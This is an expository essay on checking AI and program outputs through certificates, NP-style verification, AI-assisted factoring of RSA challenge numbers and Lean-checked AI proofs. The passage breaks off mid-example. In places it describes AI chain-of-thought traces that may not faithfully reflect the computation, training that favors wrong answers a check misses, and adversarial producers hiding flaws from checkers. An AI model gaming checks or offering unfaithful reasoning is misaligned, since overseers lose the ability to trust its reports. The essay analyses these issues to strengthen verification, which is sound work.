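# Verifying machine outputs without trusting how they were derived

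## What is checked, and what it is checked against

Verifying a machine's output means establishing that the answer given by a computer program or an AI model is correct. One way is to go over the steps that led to the answer. Another is to test the answer itself. For example, someone who doubts that 1,001 divided by 7 is 143 only has to multiply 143 by 7. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a survey of programs that supply evidence along with their answers, traces the idea back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, which describes a partial check on multiplication. The idea matters more now because AI models produce programs and proofs faster than people can read them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 filled 17 million lines of code, and computers had checked it before any person understood it.

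### The parts of the problem, in a sudoku

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits printed in it. The solver fills the blanks so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The printed grid is the *input* and the filled grid is the *output*. The *specification* defines what counts as a correct output for a given input. McConnell and colleagues split it into a precondition $\varphi(x)$, which the input $x$ must meet, and a postcondition $\psi(x,y)$, which relates the output $y$ to the input. For the sudoku, $\varphi(x)$ requires a nine-by-nine grid with a digit or a blank in each cell, and $\psi(x,y)$ requires that $y$ obey the rule about rows, columns and boxes and keep every digit printed in $x$.

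It is easy to forget to check that a finished grid matches the puzzle it is meant to solve. Without that check, a solver could return yesterday's finished grid for today's puzzle and pass. McConnell and colleagues describe the same problem with sorting programs. The checker must confirm both that the output list is in order and that it contains the same elements as the input. Otherwise, a program that always returned an empty list would pass every time.

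The *derivation* is the process that actually produced the output, whether or not anyone can see it. A sudoku solver might have reasoned from cell to cell, run a program, guessed, or copied the grid from the back page. The *checker* is the person or program that accepts or rejects the output. However the sudoku was solved, the checker looks at the same 27 groups of nine cells and compares the printed digits with the original.

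A checker can test a filled grid directly, but the sentence "this puzzle has no solution" gives it nothing to test, even if the sentence is true. The checker then needs a *certificate* (computer scientists also say *witness*), which is extra data, delivered with the output, that lets a simple check establish that the output is correct. For some unsolvable puzzles the certificate could be very short, a pointer to one blank cell whose row, column and box between them already contain all nine digits. For others it would have to list many attempted fillings and the contradiction at the end of each. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011), the checker receives the triple $(x,y,w)$, where $w$ is the certificate, and accepts only if $w$ proves that $y$ is a correct output for $x$. It must also be easy for the user to see why such a $w$ proves the answer,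 because otherwise the user would have to trust the producer's interpretation of the certificate.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output, or does so only with a stated small probability. It is *complete* if it accepts every correct output supplied with a proper certificate. For example, a sudoku checker that tests the rows and columns but not the boxes is unsound. One that compares the grid with the newspaper's printed solution may be incomplete, since a badly made puzzle can have two solutions and the newspaper prints only one. Soundness matters most to a user who distrusts the source, but it is not enough on its own, since a checker that rejects every grid is also sound.

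The "small probability" is there because some checkers make random choices. McConnell and colleagues report that, in the theory Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan started in 1989, a checker must reject a wrong output with high probability (soundness) and must accept with high probability if the program is right on *all* inputs (completeness). If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject the output.

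The *trusted base* is everything that must work properly for a check's result to be reliable. For the sudoku, it includes the checker's copy of the printed digits, the checker's understanding of the rules, and enough attention to check all 27 groups. The solver isn't in it, which is why checking is attractive. But the checker is, and even a short checker can be faulty. Alkassar and colleagues give an example from their own field, where the task is to pair off as many people as possible from a list of acceptable pairs, with nobody in two pairs. One of them had earlier published, in a book, a checker for programs that do this, but the published version didn't test whether anybody appeared twice.

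### Three grounds for accepting an answer

A person may accept an output because it passes a check, because its derivation passes a check, or because its source has a good record. People mix these reasons freely, but the reasons support different conclusions and fail in different ways.

Checking an output requires no knowledge of how it was derived. If a sound checker accepts the answer, the answer is right, even if the solver is a stranger, a secret program, or a program that somebody has tampered with. The user gains what McConnell and colleagues call *instance correctness*, which is certainty that the program worked correctly on this input, with no assurance about any other. A solver with a thousand accepted sudokus could still get the next one wrong, so each answer needs its own check.

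Checking the derivation can establish more, because a proof that a method works on every input also covers answers nobody has asked for yet. The philosopher Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes the common version of this approach for algorithms, called transparency: a person is justified in believing an output when somebody has shown the path through the algorithm that led to it. But showing how an algorithm reached an output does not show that the output is correct. McConnell and colleagues illustrate this with a program that outputs a complete record of its own run as the certificate. Anyone can replay the record and confirm that the program took those steps and ended at that output. To conclude that the output is correct, however, the user would still have to prove that steps of this kind lead to correct outputs, which amounts to proving the program correct.

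One argument for trusting a source because of its record comes from reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applies the theory to computer simulations, starting from the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually works. Durán extends it to algorithms in general, and says that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs, not just a tally of past successes. As a warning, he cites a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48 percent, so they took the original result as evidence of a real pattern. Durán objects that reproducing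 the labels, however accurately, gives no reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of the shape of his face.

Even a record that measures the right thing doesn't show which particular answers are wrong. A source that is right 99 times in 100 will still give about ten wrong answers in a thousand. But many questions have no available checker, and for those a record is much better than nothing.

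In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) borrow an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If she has always been right, others have inductive grounds for believing her next theorem, much as they do for believing a good weather forecaster. Duede and Davey deny that these grounds amount to mathematical knowledge. They regard AI systems as opaque in the same way, and propose having the system output a proof and running a transparent proof checker on it. The system remains opaque, but people no longer have to rely on its record.

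One objection is that the user then relies on the checker's track record. Philosophers debated this over the Four Color Theorem, which says that four colors suffice for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing it to 1,834 cases and running a computer on them for over a month, and no human can go through the result by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem now rested on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. Burge replied that the program merely sped up reasoning that Appel and Haken understood completely, and that people may rely on such a program as they rely on their own memory in a long proof, until they have a reason not to. Duede and Davey side with Burge. The dispute is about what kind of knowledge results, and it changes little for someone deciding whether to accept an answer, since a malfunctioning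 checker would undermine the conclusion on either view. The user still benefits, because the thing to worry about is now the checker, which is small and open to inspection.

### Why a derivation may deserve no trust

The simplest reason to check an output is that programs have bugs, even when they carry out well-understood methods. McConnell and colleagues recount that version 4.2 of Mathematica, a widely used mathematics package, returned 2 when asked to minimize $x$ subject to $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. When asked to maximize $x$ under the same conditions, it gave the result that $x$ could grow without limit. No number equals both 1 and 2, so anyone could have caught the first error by substituting the answer back into the conditions, without knowing how the package worked. Hardware can also be faulty, as when a version of the Pentium chip made division errors because its lookup table was incomplete.

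A learned model raises a different difficulty, because nobody wrote down the procedure it follows. Duede and Davey distinguish the training of a neural network from the trained network. Programmers understand the training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts millions of numerical weights to reduce error on examples. But nobody can read a method from the resulting weights, even with all of them printed out. Suppose such a network had learned to identify which maps can be colored with four colors and had never made a mistake. Its output on Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases would still not be a proof, because nobody could say what reasoning, if any, the network had carried out.

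Language models write out their reasoning, which may help with this problem, but the text can be an incomplete record of how the answer was produced. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Its *chain of thought*, the text it writes on the way to the answer, can therefore contribute to that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats this text as working memory, because in the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through it. But the network also does a good deal of computation between tokens, which the text may not record. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw trace from the summary a provider may release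 in its place, and both from the explanation the user finally sees. They note that each rewriting can remove hesitations or add coherence that the original lacked. If a model gives its answer first and explains it only on request, the explanation can't have contributed to the answer.

Sometimes the derivation is available but too long to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's mathematics blog, describes how Anthropic asked him to look at a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written as 13 million lines of code. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take about five months. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory processing it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

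That code was for Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is software for writing statements and proofs as code and checking every step. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, decides whether a proof is valid. Other parts help to find proofs, and they can be complicated and unreliable because the kernel still has to accept or reject whatever they produce. The proof therefore acts as a certificate for the theorem. *Trust*, a page of documentation on Lean, lists what stays in the trusted base, chiefly the soundness of Lean's logic, the program that implements the kernel, and the hardware and operating system. Users always have to trust the logic and some machine, but they can rely less on the kernel program by exporting the proof to a checker that other people wrote separately. This is an example of *independent verification*, a check that does not share the producer's code, data or likely mistakes.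 A valid proof establishes only the statement as someone wrote it in code, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats what that statement means as a separate question.

### Readable, faithful and correct reasoning

When a machine does supply written reasoning, the reasoning can be judged on three properties, and it can have any of them and lack another. Reasoning is *readable* if a competent person can follow and test its steps. It is *faithful* if it reflects the derivation that actually produced the output. It is *correct* if its steps are valid and together establish the output.

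Suppose a teacher asks two pupils to simplify 16/64. Ana crosses out the 6 on the top and bottom and gets 1/4. Ben copies Ana's answer, then writes that he divided the top and bottom by 16. Both answers are right and both pupils' working is readable. Ana's working is faithful because it shows what she did, but it is wrong because the same method would incorrectly turn 13/34 into 1/4. Her answer is a case of *coincidental correctness*, a right output produced by a faulty derivation. Ben's working is correct but unfaithful, because he copied the answer instead of dividing.

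Which of the two is more useful to the teacher depends on what she wants to know. Ben's two lines prove that 16/64 equals 1/4, even though he got the number by cheating, but she can't use them to predict how he will do tomorrow in another seat. Ana's working proves nothing about the fraction, but it lets the teacher predict fairly exactly which sums Ana will get wrong. Someone who only wants to accept or reject the answer in hand therefore doesn't need faithfulness, provided the written steps establish the answer, but someone who wants to trust the source on the next question does.

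A reader also cannot tell whether reasoning is faithful by rereading it. Li and colleagues define faithfulness as a relation between the text and the computation, in which the model's internal activity encodes the content of a step and that encoding helps cause the output. Correctness can in principle be judged from the text, but readability is a poor guide to it. In one of their tests, a model analyzed some C code and reported a security hole. It argued that stray null characters, which mark the end of a text in C, would make one function underestimate the space that two others needed for copying. The argument is fluent and technical, but it fails because all three functions stop at the same null character. A jury of three OpenAI models, which had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis, while two human reviewers rejected it.

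## When checking an answer costs less than finding it

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed $2^{67}-1$ among the numbers he believed to be prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and themselves. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is not prime, but his method didn't produce a factor, so a doubter had to follow his theory and repeat his calculation. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave the doubters something much easier to work with:

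$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

The story goes that Cole presented this to the American Mathematical Society in silence. He worked out the left side on one blackboard, multiplied out the right side on another, and sat down. He reportedly said later that the search took him three years of Sundays. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some adding, perhaps half an hour's work by hand.

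### Factoring with AI in 2026

The difficulty of factoring protects much of the world's encrypted data. In the RSA encryption scheme, the public key contains a large number $N$, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991, RSA Security began publishing such numbers as a challenge. Their names are confusing because the figure in the name sometimes counts decimal digits and sometimes binary ones (bits), as Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits.

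On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained that anyone could confirm this with one division. Outsiders didn't know how he had found the number. Lu said he had used paper and pencil, and the magazine presumed that he had tried primes at random, seemingly without AI. Random guessing can't have been the method, since there are more than $10^{127}$ primes of that length. But the magazine's wrong guess about his method had no bearing on whether the number was right.

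Lu published his method six days later, and *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, gives the details. He used the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size, and AI coding agents helped adapt it to graphics processors (GPUs). The sieve looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by $N$. For example, dividing $10^2 = 100$ by 91 leaves remainder 9, which is $3^2$. So 91 divides $10^2 - 3^2 = (10-3)(10+3)$, and its factors are 7 and 13. For a 260-digit number, such a pair is too hard to find directly, so the program assembles one from partial matches called relations. Lu's run collected 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and then solved a system of equations with about 656 million rows to find a combination that worked. It took about 4,900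 GPU-days, which Lu valued at about $414,000.

The RSA-260 factoring record lasted 16 days before RSA-896 was factored (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The computation took about 30 GPU-years, spread over ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks factoring records.

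*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives one sentence of explanation, the number, and two 135-digit factors. Readers can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, $919 \times 489 = 449{,}391$, and RSA-896 ends in 391. A forger could easily choose numbers that pass this test, so a serious check needs the whole product, which an ordinary computer finds in less than a millionth of a second. The search took thirty years, or about a billion seconds, which is roughly $10^{15}$ times as long as the check, ignoring the difference between the machines.

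The ratio of the work of factoring to the work of checking grows with the size of the number. *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates that factoring RSA-2048, a number of the size real systems use, would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Multiplying its two factors by long multiplication would take only about five times as many steps as multiplying Weis's.

### NP and the unproved gap

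Computer scientists have a name for yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check once somebody supplies the right evidence. The class is NP, and its definition rests on a checker, or *verifier*, $V$. A question belongs to NP if there is a verifier such that, for every instance $x$,

$$x \text{ is a yes-instance} \iff \text{there is a short } w \text{ such that } V(x,w) \text{ accepts.}$$

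Here $w$ is the certificate. "Short" means that its length is at most some fixed power of the length of $x$. $V$ must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is bounded in the same way. The two directions of the arrow are again completeness, which means that every yes-instance has some certificate that $V$ accepts, and soundness, which means that $V$ rejects any certificate a dishonest producer sends for a no-instance.

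Factoring fits when it is put as a yes-or-no question: does $N$ have a factor greater than 1 and no greater than $k$? The certificate is such a factor, and $V$ checks it by dividing $N$ by it. A fast method of answering this question would also find factors quickly. For example, it could find the smaller factor of RSA-896 in about 448 questions by halving the range of $k$ each time.

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can *answer* in polynomial time with no certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because the verifier can ignore $w$ and compute the answer directly. Whether everything in NP is also in P is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026, as Eisele notes. In November, Anthropic had reported a proof by Claude that VP and VNP, two classes that play similar roles in algebra, are different, but this does not settle P versus NP. Most specialists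 believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some questions in NP, finding the answer is much harder than checking it.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that factoring is hard. Factoring could be one of the easier problems in NP, with a fast method that nobody has found, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly. The $10^{15}$ above therefore compares multiplication with the best known factoring methods, not the best possible ones. The difference matters a great deal to anyone relying on RSA for secrecy but very little to someone deciding whether to accept Weis's factors, because multiplication would be just as good a check if somebody found a fast factoring method.

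### "There is one" and "there is none"

The words "there is" in the definition of NP matter because a claim that something exists can come with the thing itself. A producer who claims that nothing of the kind exists, or that a method works for every input, can't simply supply every case. A certificate can sometimes cover all the cases at once, but there is no general reason to expect a short one.

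Disproving a claim about every case is much easier, since one counterexample is enough. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a 1939 paper by Ott-Heinrich Keller, is about maps that take $n$ complex numbers to $n$ complex numbers by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian of such a map is the determinant of the $n \times n$ table of its partial derivatives. Where the Jacobian is not zero, the map can be undone locally, because it sends different points near each other to different places. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

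In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had a counterexample, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. He had found it using the company's model Claude Fable 5. On his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes it out in full. With the variables renamed $x$, $y$ and $z$, the map $F$ has three components:

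$$F_1 = (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$
$$F_2 = y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$
$$F_3 = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Verifying it takes two calculations and one remark.

1. Work out the nine partial derivatives and expand their determinant. Every term containing a variable cancels, which leaves $-2$.
2. Substitute the points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. All three give $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$.
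3. A map that sends different points to the same place has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise.

The substitutions take only school arithmetic. At the second point $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$. Then $F_1 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$, $F_2 = -\tfrac{12}{8} + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0$ and $F_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. Checking two of the three points would have been enough.

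The claim that the determinant equals $-2$ everywhere covers infinitely many points, but it takes little work to check. A polynomial is constant if every coefficient except the constant term is zero, and there are only finitely many coefficients. A claim about every case can therefore be easy to check if somebody knows how to reduce it to a manageable calculation.

Finding the map was harder than checking it. From the degrees involved, Tao estimates that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would have found such a map by brute force. An explanation of why the map sends three points to the same place came after the check. The map in effect multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic, and a cubic that splits into three different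 linear factors can be written as such a product in three ways, depending on which factor is set apart.

People could check the map with whatever tool they preferred. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* checks it with a short piece of Mathematica code. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the day of the announcement, uses the proof assistant Isabelle to confirm that the determinant is identically $-2$, that three distinct points share an image, and that no polynomial inverse exists. It also extends the result to every dimension above three by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged.

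The three-dimensional counterexample leaves the Jacobian conjecture open in two dimensions. Nobody has found a two-dimensional counterexample, but that is weak evidence that none exists, as the history of the three-dimensional case shows. A proof would have to cover every map with a constant nonzero Jacobian, and readers would have to check that argument instead of substituting a few points.

### Tasks where checking saves little or nothing

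Outside mathematics, checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, or more. The AI researcher Jason Wei collected examples of both in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Sudokus are much easier to check than to solve. So are the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research. Finding an answer may mean going through hundreds of websites, but a proposed answer can be looked up directly.

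Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, usually means adding them again. Any complete check must at least read both numbers and the answer, and addition takes little more work than reading. Wei puts some data-processing programs in the same group, since following another person's code can take as long as writing one's own.

He also gives cases where checking an answer is harder than producing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. No amount of computing can avoid that wait, because the evidence doesn't exist until people have eaten the diet.

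Preparation can make answers easier to check. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and a good set of test cases helps in a similar way with a program. Somebody first has to solve the problem or write the tests, so preparation saves effort when the same key or tests are used to check many answers.

Wei's main interest is in what AI systems will learn to do. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a task that a program can check is a task it can reward. His "verifier's law" makes the ease of training AI on a task proportional to the ease of checking its solutions. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

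1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely ("low noise").
5. Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, not only passed or failed.

He gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1, a packing problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on. A program can immediately measure any proposed arrangement and rank it against the others.

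Calling this a "law" overstates the evidence. Wei offers no measurement to support "proportional", and his main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have gone on to solve them. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that are easy to mark, as Wei acknowledges, so hard-to-verify tasks are missing from the comparison. His five conditions are also meant for training. Someone deciding whether to accept a single answer doesn't need to rank answers and can wait a week for a check, but still needs the fourth condition, that the check closely tracks the answer's quality. That condition deserves more suspicion than Wei's examples give it. He says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson who sees the photographs load can't tell whether a stranger can read the private messages.

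### When the producer chooses what to send

In 2022, two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether people can hand difficult work to AI systems and rely on checking what comes back. Christiano held that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field, while Wentworth denied that this holds in general. Christiano argued that it is easier to recognize a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to test a graphics processor than to build it.

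His central example was computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine for every program whether that program halts. So it can be easy to produce an object with some property even when no general method can recognize that property in objects someone else has chosen.

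This is consistent with the definition of NP, because the task has changed. A factoring program must find the factors of a number it is given, whereas Wentworth's programmer is given no problem and may pick any program that halts. RSA Security had the same freedom when it set its challenge. It could make RSA-896 quickly by multiplying two primes, but outsiders had no known practical way to confirm that the number had exactly two prime factors until Weis found them.

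Christiano replied that a checker doesn't have to deal with every object. If someone sends him a program and he can't tell whether it halts, he can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but he could ask for a taller one.

A buyer who rejects whatever he can't check gives up completeness to keep soundness. For example, a checker could accept only programs that contain no loops and no functions that call themselves. Every program it accepts will halt, but it also rejects many programs that halt, including most useful ones. A better policy is to ask for evidence along with the object. RSA Security could have convinced anyone that RSA-896 is the product of two primes by publishing the primes, though that would have spoiled the challenge of factoring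 it. A producer often knows something that would make the check easy, and a buyer can refuse the object without it.

Wentworth replied that the producer may be working against the checker. Sending back doubtful cases helps only if they look doubtful, and an adversary will look for a wrong answer that seems clear. For example, a contractor who sells a company a large piece of code can hide one security hole anywhere in it, so the company has to examine all of it. With AI, the problem can arise without malice, because training that rewards a model for passing a check favors whatever passes, including wrong answers that the check misses. This is why Wei's low-noise condition matters so much.

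Christiano granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code is secure. But he pointed out that a correct claim that it has a particular hole is usually easy to verify once somebody has shown where the hole is. People could therefore test whether code is secure by having other AI systems search for holes. He asked for an example of real software with a hole that would be hard to confirm even after someone had identified it.

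Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is little evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately confusing code, and at juries, which often can't tell which lawyer's argument is faulty. The jury example is weak, since juries go wrong for several reasons. A closer case is the false report of a security hole that fooled Li and colleagues' jury of three models. It shows that an argument about one specific hole can mislead a checker who relies on judgment. A checker who runs an attack and watches whether it succeeds is much harder to mislead.

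Christiano's plan also has a gap that better judges wouldn't close. Repeatedly finding and repairing holes makes code safer, but failing to find more does not prove that none remain. How much evidence that failure provides depends on how good the searchers are and whether they would miss the same holes as the producer.

Wentworth seems right on the general question, because his halting example is a theorem and security against every attack is a claim about every case. But a buyer rarely needs a check that works on every answer someone could send. If a sound check accepts enough useful answers, as when checking the factors of a number, an adversarial producer can do no worse than waste the buyer's time. Wentworth's worry applies fully when the only check is whether a person or a model finds the answer convincing.

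The tasks below are ordered by how much work it takes to check an answer compared with producing it, from least to most. The order is rough, particularly in the middle.

| Task | Producing the answer | Checking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factor RSA-896 | About 30 GPU-years | One multiplication |
| Find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Open for 87 years | One determinant and a few substitutions |
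| Answer a BrowseComp question | Often hundreds of websites | Look up whether the answer fits the conditions |
| Solve a sudoku | Many trial fillings | 27 groups of cells and a comparison with the printed digits |
| Solve a competition problem that has an answer key | Solve it | Compare with the key, which somebody had to prepare |
| Add two 900-digit numbers | One pass through the digits | Another pass through the digits |
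| Write a data-processing program | Write the code | Follow the code, which can take as long |
| Write an essay full of factual statements | Write it | Trace every statement, which can take longer |
| Write a program that halts | A few seconds | No method works for every program |
| Propose a healthy diet | One sentence | Years of observation |

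## Making sure the claim being checked is the intended one

A checker compares an output with a specification, so it can't reveal that somebody wrote down the wrong specification. The same trouble arises when people or models translate a theorem into code. On Xena, Buzzard gives a few lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation they amount to this:

$$\text{for all } a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

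Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's $\mathbb{N}$ includes 0. A Lean version that covers all of $\mathbb{N}$ is therefore false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still compiles the statement, because compiling only confirms that the code is well formed.

This slip is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the problem. A slip that makes the theorem easier is worse, because the proof then goes through. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the rule that $\sqrt{ab} \le (a+b)/2$ for any two non-negative numbers. If the code requires both numbers to be at least 1, Lean will accept a proof, and the theorem can carry its usual name, but it no longer covers ½ and ⅓. Mistakenly dropping an assumption does no harm if the result is still proved, since a proof of the stronger statement also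 establishes the intended one.

### Small changes that make a theorem easier

A formal statement sometimes differs from the intended claim only in the order of its words. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean project about sets of numbers with no three evenly spaced members. The paper's theorem needs one constant that works for every such set, while the Lean statement lets the constant depend on the set.

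An extra condition can also make a theorem trivial. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a theorem that can be read as being about a gambler whose gain in each round averages zero, given everything the gambler knows before the round. An early Lean version also required the gambler to know each gain before the round. But the average of an amount one already knows is that amount, so every gain had to be zero. The theorem was true, but it applied only to a gambler who never won or lost anything. The project later corrected it.

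Default values can also change a claim's meaning. Lean's functions have to return something for every input, so dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. In an example from Mickus and Petkevičius, a model wrote `12 ^ (1 / 7)` for the seventh root of 12, which is about 1.43. Lean treated `1 / 7` as division of natural numbers, which discards the remainder, so the exponent was 0 and the result was 1.

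### Why no program can settle what people meant

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean and writes "there are infinitely many primes" instead. Lean will accept a correct proof of either statement, and nothing in the code records which theorem the person wanted. A program can compare the code with another formal statement, but only after somebody has decided that the other statement has the right meaning.

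The mismatch can arise before anyone writes code. A proof can satisfy the published wording of a problem while people still dispute whether it answers the intended question. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that the proof seemed eligible for the problem's million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

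Bastounis and colleagues also argue mathematically that no program can translate every text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that defines $n_0$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which an equation $p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$, taken from a long list, has no solution in natural numbers $x_1,\dots,x_k$. The book then sets $r = 1/(n_0+1)$ and states that $(r+1)^2 = r^2+2r+1$. This statement is trivial if $n_0$ exists and meaningless if it doesn't. A faithful translator would have to tell these cases apart, which no program can do for every equation on the list, even with a device that could tell whether any given program halts.

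Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't solve this problem. For example, the equation $x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$ always has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so $n_0$ doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore gives $n_0 = 0$ and $r = 1$, and Lean accepts the remark even though the textbook's definition gives no value for $n_0$.

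The theorem rules out a program that is right about every possible text, but leaves open how well a program could do on the texts mathematicians actually write. A translator could also write "assuming that $n_0$ exists" into the Lean statement, where a reader would see it. The example of odd and prime numbers is a better argument, because the mathematics is easy but the translator still has to know what the person meant.

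### OpenAI's October 2026 papers

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Some of the files prove only intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before finishing the translations into Lean.

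One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive. Qiu and colleagues mention another paper, whose theorem requires a two-dimensional shape built from triangles. The Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on the code.

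These cases show that readers can't tell what Lean has checked just from knowing that a result "comes with Lean code", though they don't show that any of the 38 theorems is false. Buzzard writes that nobody has yet done the comparison systematically for many of the other papers, but that he has no reason to expect failures.

For some theorems, the comparison is a large job. Human experts have reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but it doesn't cover everything. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions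 that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

He adds that the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This has some force, though it sounds circular, because if someone had garbled the definition of one sporadic group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and unprovable. The proof doesn't protect against the opposite mistake, such as an entry so broad that it includes groups that don't belong, because that kind of error makes the theorem easier to prove.

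### A valid proof that is not the written one

Even with the right statement, the proof in Lean may not be the proof in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues tested this with a short claim: if $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, then $p(x) \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. They gave ChatGPT-6 a bad proof of it and asked for a Lean version. The bad proof factorizes the polynomial as

$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

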